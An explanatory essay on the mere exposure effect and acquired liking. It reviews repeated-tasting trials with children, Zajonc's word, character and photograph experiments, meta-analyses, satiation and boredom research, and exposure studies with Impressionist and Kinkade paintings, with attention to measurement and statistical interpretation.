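# Mere exposure, repeated tasting and the psychology of acquired liking

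## What it means to acquire a liking, and how liking is measured

The mere exposure effect is a rise in liking for something after repeated encounters with it that carry no reward, argument or other consequence. Psychologists have tested for it with nonsense words, shapes, faces and sounds, and nutrition researchers rely on the same idea when they ask parents to keep offering a vegetable their child has refused. People also acquire likings in other ways, often during the same meal, which makes the effect of exposure alone rather hard to isolate.

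A two-year-old may spit out her first spoonful of artichoke purée but, if her nursery offers it again every few days, eat most of the pot without coaxing by the eighth offer. *Learning to Eat Vegetables in Early Life* (Caton, Blundell and colleagues, 2014) pooled data on 332 children aged 4 to 38 months in Britain, Denmark and France, who were each offered artichoke purée five to ten times. It classed 40% as "learners", whose intake rose from offer to offer. Another 21% ate more than three-quarters of their serving every time, 16% were still eating less than 10 g by the fifth offer, and the rest followed no steady pattern. Parents may never see their child's intake rise, because most give up on a food after fewer than five offers, according to *Complementary Feeding Strategies to Facilitate Acceptance of Fruits and Vegetables*.

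### What may have changed in the child

The girl may now like artichoke, but several different changes could explain why she eats it, and she need not have undergone all of them.

Liking is how pleasant a person finds a food. Wanting is the motivation to get it or return to it. The two usually occur together, but not always. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, begins with the puzzle that an animal can want what it does not like, or like something and make no effort to get it. Addiction is the standard example of wanting that continues after the pleasure has gone. *Food Liking but Not Wanting Decreases* reports a milder example in women who had lost at least 5% of their weight by dieting. Their liking for food fell but their wanting did not, although wanting varied so much between the women that a larger sample might have revealed a change.

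She may also have become more willing to try. Food neophobia, the reluctance to eat unfamiliar foods, can keep a child from ever tasting a food, and it can fade without the child coming to like the taste more. *To Taste or Not to Taste* (Johnson and Johnson, 2025) describes a preschool trial in which Izumi and colleagues added extra fruit and vegetables to the menu for eight months. The children became more willing than a comparison group to try three of nine target foods, but they didn't like any of the vegetables more than the comparison group did.

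The amount eaten is a fourth matter, and it depends on hunger as well as taste. Recognition is knowing that one has met a thing before; the girl may recognise the purée and still dislike it. Finally, she may have come to believe that the purée is safe, or that older children eat it. Beliefs can change the taste itself, or at least how people report it. *Food packaging cues influence taste perception and increase effort provision* describes an experiment in which packaging cues changed how children perceived a snack and made them work harder to get it.

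### Mere exposure and the other routes to a liking

The social psychologist Robert Zajonc named the effect. In *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1965) defined mere exposure as a condition that "just makes the given stimulus accessible to the individual's perception", and proposed that repeated exposure is enough to improve a person's attitude to the stimulus. His hypothesis was that liking can rise without rewards or arguments, though he did not deny that these also change attitudes.

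He did not claim to be the first to describe the effect. The German psychologist Gustav Fechner had discussed it in an 1876 book on aesthetics, and Edward Titchener wrote in a 1910 textbook of a "glow of warmth" that people feel in the presence of something familiar. Titchener tied the liking to the feeling of familiarity, a link that later experimenters tested.

Zajonc used "mere" strictly, to exclude other influences on liking. He noted that advertisers professed great faith in exposure but seldom relied on it alone, since they nearly always showed the product next to something attractive. He similarly objected that studies of contact between racial groups could not isolate the effect of contact, because the people in them had also cooperated and depended on one another.

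The advertisers' method is an attempt at evaluative conditioning, a change in liking for something because it occurred together with something already liked or disliked. Flavour-flavour learning is evaluative conditioning with food, as when a child comes to like artichoke because it has been paired with sweetness. In flavour-consequence learning, the flavour is followed by a welcome bodily effect, such as that of energy or caffeine. When the effect comes from energy, most trials use the name flavour-nutrient learning. Persuasion by argument differs from all of these because it works through reasons. A parent who tells a child that artichokes are good for her is making a claim the child can doubt or reject, and can persuade her before she has tasted anything.

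Experimenters distinguish the ways people come to like a food by changing the recipe. In Caton and colleagues' data, children received one of three artichoke purées: a basic one with 48 kcal per 100 g, one with added sugar at 51 kcal, or one with sunflower oil at 144 kcal. Every child got the basic purée before and after the series, so any extra liking due to the sugar or oil would have to appear when neither was present. The basic group is needed because pairing a flavour with sugar or oil also exposes the child to that flavour. A researcher who serves only sweetened artichoke and sees intake rise cannot tell whether the pairing or the exposure caused the increase.

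Even this design can mislead, as a recent trial with adults shows. Jakobsen, Byrne and Andersen (2026), in *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, asked 70 people in Denmark to eat twelve portions of fava beans at home over three weeks, either plain, with barbecue spice, or fried in rapeseed oil. Liking for plain beans rose by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale in the plain group and stayed flat in the other two. But the plain group had practised on the dish that everyone ate at the final test, whereas the others had tasted plain beans only once before, at the first session, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that exposure works better than association. Five of the 27 people in the plain group also dropped out, and none did in the other groups. If those five left because they didn't want to eat more plain beans, the average among those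 who stayed would overstate the rise in liking.

Tasting at home or in a nursery is rarely "mere" exposure in Zajonc's sense, because the child also swallows calories and an adult may smile. Johnson, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *A longitudinal intervention to improve young children’s liking and consumption*, evaluated a Colorado preschool programme that offered children jicama, a crisp root vegetable, once a week for eight weeks, alongside puppet shows and games. They suggest that the cheerful setting may explain the size of their results. That makes the programme a poor test of mere exposure, whatever its merits as a way to feed children.

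### Ways of measuring

The simplest way to measure liking is to ask. Adults mark a nine-point scale or a ten-centimetre line, and small children point to one of three faces, for "yummy", "just OK" or "yucky". A three-face scale is coarse, and it can't record an increase in liking for a child who starts at "yummy". In the Colorado study, 54.7% of the children in the programme chose "yummy" for jicama before the programme began. People may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear, and someone who refuses to taste a food can't rate it. Johnson and colleagues left refusers out of the liking analysis but entered them as zero grams in the intake analysis, which is reasonable, but it means the two results describe somewhat different sets of children.

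In a forced choice, a person picks which of two things they prefer. This avoids the problem of people tending to call everything nice, but it shows only the order of their preferences, so someone who picks artichoke over celeriac may dislike both.

Weighing the food before and after a child eats measures intake without requiring the child to understand a rating scale. In *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, Karagiannaki, Ritz and colleagues (2021) served kindergarten children 100 g of sliced daikon, a white radish, with a second 100 g on request, and weighed the leftovers to a tenth of a gram. But intake also reflects appetite. In the artichoke data, the plate-clearers scored lower than the non-eaters on a questionnaire about how readily they feel full. Because they ate nearly everything from the start, their intake could not increase much even if their liking did.

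To measure wanting, researchers count how many times a person will press a button to earn a food, or record whether people return to a café or replay a song. Return visits have the advantage of being ordinary behaviour, but they can also come from habit or a lack of other cafés nearby.

Implicit tests are designed to measure attitudes without asking about them. Typically a person makes quick choices or sorts pictures, and the researcher infers an attitude from the reaction times. One argument for these tests is that people know what they like but not what they want. *Nuts, Energy Balance and Body Weight*, a review, states roughly this as a fact, but *Assessing food appeal and desire to eat* says that nobody had empirically tested the idea that people cannot tell the two apart. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* raises the possibility that wanting, not liking, drives the impulse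 to approach or consume. If so, even a perfect implicit test of liking would often fail to predict what people do.

Researchers have to test recognition separately from liking. Karagiannaki's team showed each child a piece of a vegetable and noted whether the child had tasted it before, which is practical with three-year-olds but leaves room for guessing. A stricter method is to present an old item with a new one and ask which is old. Someone who remembers neither will be right half the time, which gives the researcher a baseline for comparison.

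### Reading the numbers

A rise of 1.32 points is hard to judge without knowing how much people's scores differ anyway. Researchers therefore usually calculate the effect size d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. In Jakobsen and colleagues' plain-bean group, average liking rose from 5.09 to 6.41, with standard deviations of 1.57 before and 1.9 after, or about 1.74 combined. So d is 1.32 / 1.74, or 0.76. Dividing by the first standard deviation alone gives 0.84, and comparing the change in this group with the change in the barbecue group (a fall of 0.24) gives about 0.92. All three are legitimate but answer slightly different questions, so a reader needs to know what the researcher compared with what to interpret a reported "d = 0.8".

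If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 between exposed and unexposed people means the average exposed person scores higher than about 69% of the unexposed. Other studies report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures the direction and strength of the straight-line relationship between two quantities. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.24, so the same result can look much weaker when reported as r.

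A correlation measures how closely data follow a straight line, but liking may follow an inverted U, rising with the first exposures, reaching a peak and then falling. In an invented example, people rate a tune 4.0 at first, 5.0 after five hearings, 5.5 after ten, 5.0 after twenty and 4.2 after forty. Liking rises by 1.5 points over the first ten hearings, but r across the five points is about −0.19, so a researcher who looked only at the correlation would report that repetition slightly reduces liking. One who tested only at the start and after forty hearings would find almost no change.

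### Why a control group matters

Scores also change without any intervention. The Colorado researchers followed children in the programme for two years and compared them with children at preschools that did not run it. They weighed how much jicama the children ate, and how much edamame (young soybeans), which the programme never served.

| Average grams eaten | Before | After the programme | Two years later |
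| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jicama, programme | 16.7 | 34.1 | 37.3 |
| Jicama, control | 7.3 | 10.6 | 20.3 |
| Edamame, programme | 7.6 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
| Edamame, control | 7.5 | 9.5 | 28.9 |

The first row shows that the programme group's intake rose by 20.6 g over two years, but the control children's intake also rose, by 13.0 g. The programme therefore cannot be credited with the whole gain. The early difference between the groups was solid (d = 0.67 for the change in intake), but by the end it had shrunk to 7.6 g, which could be due to chance. Ratings of jicama improved in both groups, and the programme group's larger improvement was not statistically reliable either. Edamame is the most telling case, since the children who had not taken part in the programme ended up eating the most of it.

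Johnson and colleagues attribute the drift to development, because neophobia tends to fade after the age of five. Testing may also contribute, since children taste the food at each test. In the daikon study, the control children received no exposure sessions, but they had four rounds of tests, each with a taste and a snack, and their liking and intake also rose over six months. Karagiannaki and colleagues take this to suggest that a few small exposures are enough. Age could equally explain the rise, because the study had no untested group for comparison. A third cause is statistical. If researchers select children because they gave a vegetable a low score on one day, some of those children will have scored it lower than they usually would, and their next score will tend to be higher.

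Corsini (2013) found similar drift in a trial of repeated tasting with sticker rewards, where intake of the target vegetable rose in every group, including the controls. Different measures can also drift in different directions. *An in-home intervention of parent-implemented strategies to increase child vegetable intake* reports that children in both groups had tried about three more vegetables in the year after treatment ended, but their average liking for vegetables fell between the start of the study and the end of that year.

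The best way to tell whether a treatment changed children's liking is to compare them with an untreated group that differs from them only by chance. *Eating for pleasure or profit* (Cooke, Chambers and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial with such a group, in which 422 children had either twelve daily tastings, with or without a reward, or no treatment. Other researchers compare each child's response to a treated food with the same child's response to an untreated one. This controls for age and mood, but it can hide an effect if learning spreads from one food to another. *Increasing vegetable intakes* summarises a study by Ahern and colleagues in which 29 children had eight servings of one vegetable purée plain, eight of another with apple, and none of a third. Intake of all three rose by similar amounts. Without a group of untreated children, the researchers could not tell whether the servings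 had no effect or their effect had spread to the third purée.

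## Laboratory experiments with unfamiliar words, shapes and symbols

A child in a tasting trial already has opinions about vegetables, and what she learns from one purée may carry over to the next. Psychologists can avoid much of this by using unfamiliar material, such as invented words, and varying which items each person sees often. Zajonc's experiments became the model for this work. He had started with counts of how often words appear in print, and he needed experiments because of a problem with those counts.

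### Common words and pleasant meanings

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the published version of his 1965 report, Zajonc used a count based on about 4.5 million words of print, in which "happiness" occurred 761 times and "unhappiness" 49 times. To get beyond hand-picked examples, he gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 126 pairs, the word that most students preferred was also the more common one. Among the 77 pairs on which the students agreed most, there were only six exceptions. Some of these had mundane explanations. For example, "invalid" is more common than "valid" partly because it also means a sick person.

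Ratings of adjectives and vegetables showed the same pattern. Another researcher had asked students how much they would like a person described by each of 555 adjectives, and their ratings correlated at 0.83 with the logarithm of the adjective's frequency. High-school students rated vegetables, and for the seven with production figures, their order of preference almost exactly matched the ranking by tonnage grown in 1963 (a rank correlation of 0.96).

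None of this shows that exposure causes liking, since farmers may grow a lot of corn simply because people like it. Zajonc made the same point about roses. In the 1965 draft, he suggested that liking and exposure could each increase the other. In his account, many Europeans shuddered at the thought of eating corn and seldom saw any, while Americans liked it and grew more, so taste and production would reinforce each other.

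A third explanation does not require exposure and liking to affect each other at all. English seems to have more words for bad things than for good ones, partly because prefixes like "un-" and "in-" mostly attach to favourable words. When a colleague of Zajonc's had students sort adjectives into good and bad, the bad pile was about 2.3 times as large. If people talk about good and bad things equally often, each bad word will be used less often on average because there are more of them. In Zajonc's pairs, the preferred words were on average 2.3 times as frequent as their opposites, which is about what this explanation predicts. Zajonc replied that if use makes a word more pleasant, a language would need a large supply of negative words. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

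His best correlation (0.84) was between how common a letter is and how much people like its look. People don't choose the letters in a word for their appearance, so liking is unlikely to explain why some letters are more common, though common letters may also differ from rare ones in shape.

Modern data of this kind have the same weakness. In *BRAND*, a database of ratings for brands and logos, more familiar brands were also better liked (r = 0.73). The accompanying paper presents this as support for the mere exposure effect, but the support is weak because people also become familiar with brands by buying the ones they like.

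### Turkish words, Chinese-like characters and yearbook photographs

In 1960, Johnson, Thomson and Frincke had people look at nonsense words and say each one aloud once, twice, five or ten times. Their ratings rose for the words they saw more than once. But everyone saw "jandara" ten times and "mecburi" once, so the result might have depended on those particular words.

Zajonc tested 72 participants with twelve seven-letter words that he presented as Turkish. Each participant saw two of the words 25 times, two ten times, two five times, two twice, two once and two not at all. Zajonc used a Latin square to rotate the words among these frequencies, so that each word appeared at every frequency, but for different participants. Each participant saw 86 cards in random order, for about two seconds each. The experimenter pronounced the word on each card and the participant repeated it. Participants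 believed that they were in a study of how people pronounce foreign words. The experimenter told them only afterwards that the words were adjectives, and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or good.

Saying a word 25 times also makes it easier to say, and people might favour words they can pronounce. When Zajonc asked 22 other students how hard the words were to pronounce, the easier ones tended to have higher "goodness" ratings (r = 0.46). So he repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters, which participants couldn't pronounce even in their heads. In a third experiment, he told University of Michigan students that he was studying visual memory, showed them yearbook photographs of men at Michigan State, and asked how much they might like each man.

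| What people saw | Average rating after 0 exposures | After 25 exposures | Rise | Items that scored higher after 5–25 exposures than after 0–2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Turkish" words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 1.05 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 1.11 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 | 0.82 | 9 of 12 |

The middle of the scale is 3, so people went from slightly unfavourable to only slightly favourable. Still, a rise of about one point on a seven-point scale is a fair amount for a minute or less of looking.

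The last column matters because Zajonc's significance tests measured whether the results would hold for other people, not for other words or faces. The results were clearly significant in all three experiments (p < .001), but for generalizing to other words or faces, the relevant sample is only twelve items. If exposure had no effect, all twelve words would improve only about once in 4,096 tries, but at least nine of the twelve photographs would improve about 7% of the time. The third experiment alone is therefore weaker evidence about faces in general than its p-value suggests.

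Asking people to guess meanings also creates a problem. If pleasant words are more common, a participant who sees one "Turkish adjective" 25 times might reason that it is a common word and therefore probably a nice one. She could then rate it highly without liking it. Zajonc recognised that meaning might influence the answers in his first two experiments, and he chose photographs partly for that reason. The photograph experiment's question was the least open to this problem, but its results were the least consistent across items.

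### The shape of the curve

In all three experiments, ratings rose roughly in a straight line when Zajonc plotted them against the logarithm of the number of exposures. With this pattern, going from one exposure to five raises ratings as much as going from five to 25.

If ratings of the Turkish words rise linearly with log(n + 1), where n is the number of exposures, the gain from each further exposure shrinks quickly. The 1 is added because zero has no logarithm. On a line through the two averages in the table, the first exposure adds roughly 0.22 points and the twenty-fifth adds roughly 0.01.

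Zajonc used this to explain why Amster and Glasman found no effect when they repeated the procedure with ordinary English words. On the line just drawn, someone who has already met a word 1,000 times gains only about 0.003 points from meeting it ten more times. Exposure should therefore matter most for new things and hardly at all for things people know well. That is a testable prediction, although it also makes it easy to explain away any null result with familiar material.

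Although a logarithmic curve rises indefinitely, Zajonc did not claim that liking would. He wrote that the neat relationship might break down under some conditions, and asked for research on much larger numbers of exposures.

### What the pooled experiments add

Zajonc's procedure became the standard one, and Gordon and Holyoak (1983) describe much the same steps as typical of the field.

Robert Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, pooled the results of 208 experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's paper in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, which converts to an effect size of about 0.54 (d = 2r / √(1 − r²)). If liking scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen exposed item has about a 65% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unexposed one (the normal probability for 0.54 / √2), compared with 50% if exposure had no effect.

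This translation assumes equal numbers of exposed and unexposed ratings, bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and independent ratings. The ratings are usually not independent, because the same person rates both kinds of item, so 65% indicates roughly how large the effect is but does not predict how any one person will respond.

Bornstein also found larger effects in experiments that used brief exposures rather than long ones, complex designs rather than simple ones, and sequences that mixed different items rather than repeating a single item many times in a row. Effects tended to be larger when there was a delay before the rating. They usually peaked within ten to twenty exposures, and in some experiments liking fell after that. Effects were smaller in children, so the overall average may not apply to them.

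These comparisons are between experiments that were not randomly assigned to use brief exposures or complex shapes. A laboratory that uses complex shapes may also use more exposures or different instructions. The list is useful for designing new studies, but it is weaker evidence about causes than any one of Zajonc's three experiments.

An average correlation can hide an inverted U, so Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, analysed whole curves, 268 of them from 81 articles. A simple curve of this kind has the form

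liking = a + b·n + c·n²

where n is again the number of exposures. If b is positive and c negative, liking rises at first and peaks at n = −b / 2c. With invented values of b = 0.10 and c = −0.002, the peak comes at 25 exposures and liking is back where it began at 50. Montoya and colleagues found this combination, a positive slope with a negative squared term, and describe it as consistent with an inverted U.

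The pattern appeared for every type of visual item but not for sounds, which is surprising, since many people say they get sick of songs. It appeared when each exposure lasted less than ten seconds or more than a minute, but not at durations in between, for no obvious reason. It appeared both in mixed sequences and in runs of a single item. This needn't contradict Bornstein, who compared the size of the effect in the two kinds of sequence, not the shape of the curve. The pattern also appeared when people rated the items after all the exposures. Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing model of the effect accounts for all these results.

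A negative squared term can appear even when liking never falls, because a quadratic fitted to a curve that rises ever more slowly can still turn down. For example, log(n + 1) always rises with n, but the quadratic that best fits its values at Zajonc's six frequencies has a negative squared term and peaks at about 20 exposures. A negative squared term is therefore consistent with a decline but doesn't prove one. Evidence of a real decline has to come from experiments that continue well past the peak, such as those on boredom.

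The timing of the rating matters too. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* points out that ratings tend to fall in studies where people judge the same pictures repeatedly, but rise in studies where people look first and judge later. People who rate the same pictures repeatedly may be getting tired of rating as much as of the pictures.

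### How far to trust the ratings

The Latin square design gives good evidence that exposure caused ratings to rise. Every item appeared at every frequency, so the qualities of particular items can't explain the rise.

It is less clear what about repeated exposure produces the effect. In Zajonc's experiment, the two items shown 25 times each took up 50 of the 86 cards, so they dominated the session as well as being familiar. People had also seen them more recently. In a random order, an average of about two other cards follow the last appearance of an item shown 25 times, compared with about 42 after the only appearance of an item shown once. If recency explained the whole effect, a delay before the rating should weaken it, but Bornstein found that a delay tended to strengthen it. Gordon and Holyoak caution more generally that, even with minimal instructions, people probably do more during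 the exposures than build up a feeling.

Participants may also guess what the experimenter wants. Each of Zajonc's participants saw some items far more often than others, and could easily have suspected that this was the point. He gave them cover stories, and in a fourth experiment he measured something harder to fake, the change in the skin's electrical conductance when a nonsense word appeared. The response shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. But skin conductance measures arousal, which can fall without the person coming to like the word.

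A better answer came from outside the laboratory. According to Puzzlewocky's *The Mere Exposure Effect*, an informal website on psychology, Zajonc's team placed a small box containing a single Turkish or Turkish-sounding word on the front pages of two Michigan student newspapers over several weeks. Some words appeared more often at one university and others at the other. Editors told curious readers only that the advertiser wished to remain anonymous. When the team then sent students a questionnaire about what the words might mean, the students gave more positive meanings to the words that had appeared more often. They had little reason to connect the questionnaire with a theory about repetition, although they could still have inferred that common words have positive meanings. Experiments with masked presentation try to prevent people from noticing the repetition at all.

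Publication bias is harder to deal with. If journals prefer positive results, the experiments that reach a meta-analysis will overstate the effect. Suppose a laboratory tests a correlation in 40 people. The correlation must be at least 0.31 to be significant by the usual standard, so if only significant results get published, every published correlation from such a study will be at least 0.31, even if the true one is 0.10. Pooling many such studies makes the estimate very precise, but it will still be too high.

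The inverted U may make this worse. Researchers can report a rise in liking as mere exposure and a fall as boredom, but a flat line is hard to publish as either. The theory also allows a flat line if the first and last ratings fall on opposite sides of the peak, so it is hard to say what result would count against it unless the researcher has predicted where the peak will be.

Preregistration would help with both problems, because researchers would have to publish their prediction and analysis plan before collecting data. All of Bornstein's experiments, and most of those that Montoya and colleagues pooled, predate the practice. Some later results are more mixed than the averages suggest. In *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference*, a small study that included neutral faces, two groups who had just meditated preferred the faces they had seen before,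 but the control group did not. The true average seems likely to be somewhat below 0.26, but the published averages don't show how far below. It is unlikely to be zero, given the balanced designs and the newspaper experiment.

The standard experiment is also short, so it gives little evidence of whether a liking lasts. Abraham Maslow ran a longer one in 1937. He showed a class 15 paintings on four successive days, and six days later the students liked them better than 15 unfamiliar paintings by the same artists. When he asked towards the end whether anyone wanted to change seats, nobody did. But Zajonc thought the controls were poor in this early work, where the teacher was often the experimenter and students could hear each other's answers.

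Few of these experiments asked people to choose anything they would use. A 1963 experiment by Becknell, Wilson and Baird came closer. They showed women nonsense syllables one, four, seven or ten times, then offered them boxes of nylon stockings with the syllables as brand names. The women tended to pick the brand they had seen more often. Zajonc called this a "clear tendency" in his 1965 draft but dropped the word "clear" from the published paper.

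People can also be more curious about things they like less. Albert Harrison, in work that Zajonc reported, measured how much one group of people liked a set of nonsense words, characters and photographs, and how much another group explored them. Liking and exploration had correlations between −0.60 and −0.69, so the second group tended to explore an item more if the first group liked it less. Someone who rates a familiar character higher may still turn to look at a new one.

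## Experiments on boredom, satiation and things disliked from the start

Repetition can fail to create a liking for at least three reasons. A person may tire of the thing, may have disliked it from the start, or may notice its faults as they get to know it. Ratings can fall in all three cases, so a researcher can't tell from the ratings alone which has happened. The remedies differ. Someone who is sick of a song may enjoy it again after a month without it, but a month away from a bad painting won't remove its faults.

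### Boredom with simple images

Bornstein's pooled results suggested that repetition increases liking more for complex designs than for simple ones, but he was comparing different experiments. In *Boredom as a Limiting Condition on the Mere Exposure Effect*, Bornstein, Kale and Cornell (1990) tested this directly with simple line drawings and more complex images such as optical illusions. Repetition increased liking more for the complex images, and people tired of the simple ones fairly soon. In a second experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored showed a weaker exposure effect.

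The questionnaire result is the weaker evidence. Experimenters can decide how often someone sees a drawing, but not whether that person bores easily, and people who bore easily may also pay less attention to the slides. The comparison between images is also imperfect, since an optical illusion is more interesting than a line drawing as well as more complex.

Other results on complexity are mixed. Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*, notes that six of the nine published studies in Bornstein's review found stronger effects for complex items. If complexity made no difference, at least six of nine studies would favor complex items by chance about a quarter of the time. Daniel Berlyne found in 1970 that people preferred complex abstract paintings to simple ones, and Zajonc and colleagues found the reverse two years later. But Zajonc's team used parts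 of paintings as their simple items, assuming that a detail is simpler than the whole.

The number of exposures before boredom sets in varies between experiments. In some, liking falls after a handful of exposures, but Zajonc and colleagues twice found no fall after 80 or more. Both results are consistent with two-factor theory, which treats liking as a balance between growing comfort and growing boredom, and with the inverted U that Montoya and colleagues fitted.

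### Satiation, and recovery from it

The evidence from food is clearer, because researchers can compare a food someone has just eaten with one they haven't. Barbara Rolls and colleagues (1981), in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, had people rate the taste of several foods, eat one of them for lunch, and rate them all again. Liking fell more for the food they had eaten than for the others, and people ate more of a second course if it was a different food. Fullness alone should have made every food less attractive, so the extra fall for the eaten food must have to do with its taste, smell or texture. Researchers call this extra fall sensory-specific satiety.

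To find out whether the decline within a single meal also builds up from day to day, Hetherington, Bell and Rolls (2000), in *Effects of Repeat Consumption on Pleasantness, Preference and Intake*, gave people the same snack every day. Chocolate became less pleasant during the study, but bread and butter held steady. So daily repetition can reduce the pleasantness of a food that people like very much without affecting a plain staple. Perhaps this is because staples are less intense. A well-liked food also starts with a higher rating, which can drop further.

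The decline depends partly on what people notice. Redden (2008), in *Reducing Satiation*, fed people a series of jelly beans, labelling each bean by number for some and by flavour for others. Enjoyment fell more slowly among those who saw the flavours. Both groups ate the same beans, so the labels must have made the difference, presumably by drawing attention to how one bean differed from the last. Someone who has eaten twenty jelly beans may have had only three cherry ones, so thinking of them by flavour may make them seem less repetitive.

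Galak and Redden's review *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (2018) groups the causes of satiation into signals from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflection on how much they have had. Enjoyment usually recovers after a break, and because reflection plays a role, recovery depends on memory as well as time. In *Variety Amnesia* (2009), Galak, Redden and Kruger found that people recovered faster if they were prompted to recall the other things of the same kind they had enjoyed since becoming satiated.

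Recovery matters for the laboratory curves too. Most experimenters collect ratings straight after the last exposure, when satiation is strongest. If an image has become both more likeable and temporarily tiresome, an immediate rating will reflect both, while a rating a week later will mostly reflect the liking. That could be why Bornstein found larger exposure effects when there was a delay. So a downturn at 50 exposures doesn't show that people have stopped liking the image; a researcher would have to test them again after a break to show that.

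### Things people dislike at first

In *Drive and Predisposition as Factors in the Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Brickman, Redfield and colleagues (1972) found that seeing a picture repeatedly made people like it more if their first reaction was favourable and less if it was unfavourable. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in liking for pictures people disliked at first, because unusually low first ratings tend to rise on a second test.

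In *The Effects of Picture Content and Exposure Frequency*, Perlman and Oskamp (1971) used photographs of Black and white men in flattering, neutral or unflattering settings. Repetition clearly improved ratings of the men in flattering settings, slightly improved ratings of those in neutral settings, and slightly lowered ratings of those in unflattering ones. But anyone who saw a man's photograph ten times also saw the setting ten times. The fall in ratings could therefore be evaluative conditioning, in which people come to associate the man with the unpleasantness of the setting, so the study can't show that exposure to the man himself made people like him less.

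Later studies also found that repetition does less to increase liking for disliked things, but not that it always makes people dislike them more. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, suggest why results might vary. In their experiments, people came to like items more when they saw them more often than others, but their opinions of those items also became more extreme. Both changes raise the rating of something pleasant, but for something unpleasant, the increased liking raises the rating while the more extreme opinion lowers it.

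A hypothetical example shows how this could produce contradictory findings. Suppose that people rate pictures from −3 to 3, and that repetition makes every rating 20% more extreme and then adds 0.3. A picture that starts at 1 rises to 1.5, and one that starts at −1 rises to −0.9, but one that starts at −2 falls to −2.1. Two laboratories could then get opposite results from "disliked" pictures because one chose pictures that people disliked more.

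### Impressionist paintings in a lecture hall

The experiments described so far used pictures that people had little reason to consider good or bad art. James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, wanted to know whether exposure helps keep famous paintings famous. He chose 66 pairs of Impressionist works, each pair by the same artist and similar in date, style and subject. He and an assistant searched Cornell's libraries for every reproduction of these works and found 4,232 in 980 books. Cutting used the number of reproductions of each picture as a proxy for how often people had seen it.

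Students preferred the more often printed picture of a pair 59% of the time, although they said they recognised only 2.7% of the pictures. The preference was the same whether or not they had taken an art history course. But quality might explain the result, if better paintings are both more popular and more often printed. One of Cutting's replies was to show some of the pairs to children aged six to nine, who had seen little art. They chose the more often printed picture only 51% of the time, and seemed to prefer bright colours. This counts against quality as the explanation only if untrained children can recognise it, and judging paintings may take more practice than they had had.

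Cutting also replied with an experiment in which he showed slides from 51 of the pairs over 21 lectures in a perception course, each for about two seconds and without comment. He showed the less often printed picture of each pair four times and its partner once, never on successive days. At the next class, 116 students chose between the pictures in each pair. They picked the more often printed one 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs among students two years earlier who had not seen the slides. The share fell in 41 of 50 pairs, with one tie.

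That is a large shift for so little viewing. The average student attended 18 of the 21 lectures and so saw the favoured picture between three and four times, for about seven seconds in all. The test came 12 to 84 days after the exposures. Still, the slides only cancelled the earlier preference and did not clearly reverse it.

The experiment gives good evidence that exposure can change which of two respectable paintings people choose. The evidence would be stronger if Cutting had assigned students to the slides at random, instead of comparing two years, or if he had favoured the more common picture in half of the pairs. The experiment can't show that quality is irrelevant, because all the paintings were by well-known Impressionists and he didn't compare them with any that critics consider bad.

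### Thomas Kinkade and the faults that viewers may come to see

Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, repeated the lecture-hall procedure with paintings they considered bad. They compared 48 paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages and landscapes whose work critics had called kitsch, with 12 by the English Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais. The paintings were little-known landscapes of roughly similar subject and colour. Over seven weeks of classes, 57 students saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times. The students then rated all 60 on a ten-point scale, as did a control group who had seen none of them in class.

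According to *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, the controls rated Kinkade 5.8 on average and the exposed students rated him 4.92. For Millais, the controls averaged 5.22 and the exposed students 5.67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A University of Leeds press release, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that people liked Millais more after exposure, but the evidence supports only the fall for Kinkade.

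Meskin thinks repeated viewing helped the students see what was wrong with the paintings. In *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), he compares them to a badly made ale, which may seem fine at the first sip and undrinkable after a few pints. The control group's ratings fit this explanation in one respect, because they put Kinkade slightly above the middle of the scale and ahead of Millais. The students therefore probably didn't dislike Kinkade's work from the start, which makes Brickman's kind of explanation less likely. Meskin's team also resist calling the paintings "negative" stimuli in the psychologists' usual sense.

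Boredom is harder to rule out. Four out of five pictures were Kinkades, so the exposed students may have tired of his cottages as a group, however good or bad each one was. A set with 48 paintings by Millais and 12 by Kinkade would have tested this. A second round of ratings after a few months' break would also have tested it, since boredom should fade in that time, while students who had learned to see a painting's faults would probably still notice them.

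It is also doubtful that a few glances reveal a painting's faults. Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, points out that people in these experiments usually say how much they like a picture in under a second, and that this may be a gut reaction rather than a considered judgement. The philosopher Richard Wollheim spent two hours on average in front of a painting before judging it, while the critic Clement Greenberg was known for deciding in a split second. A viewer can at least notice garish colour, one of the faults Meskin mentions, quickly.

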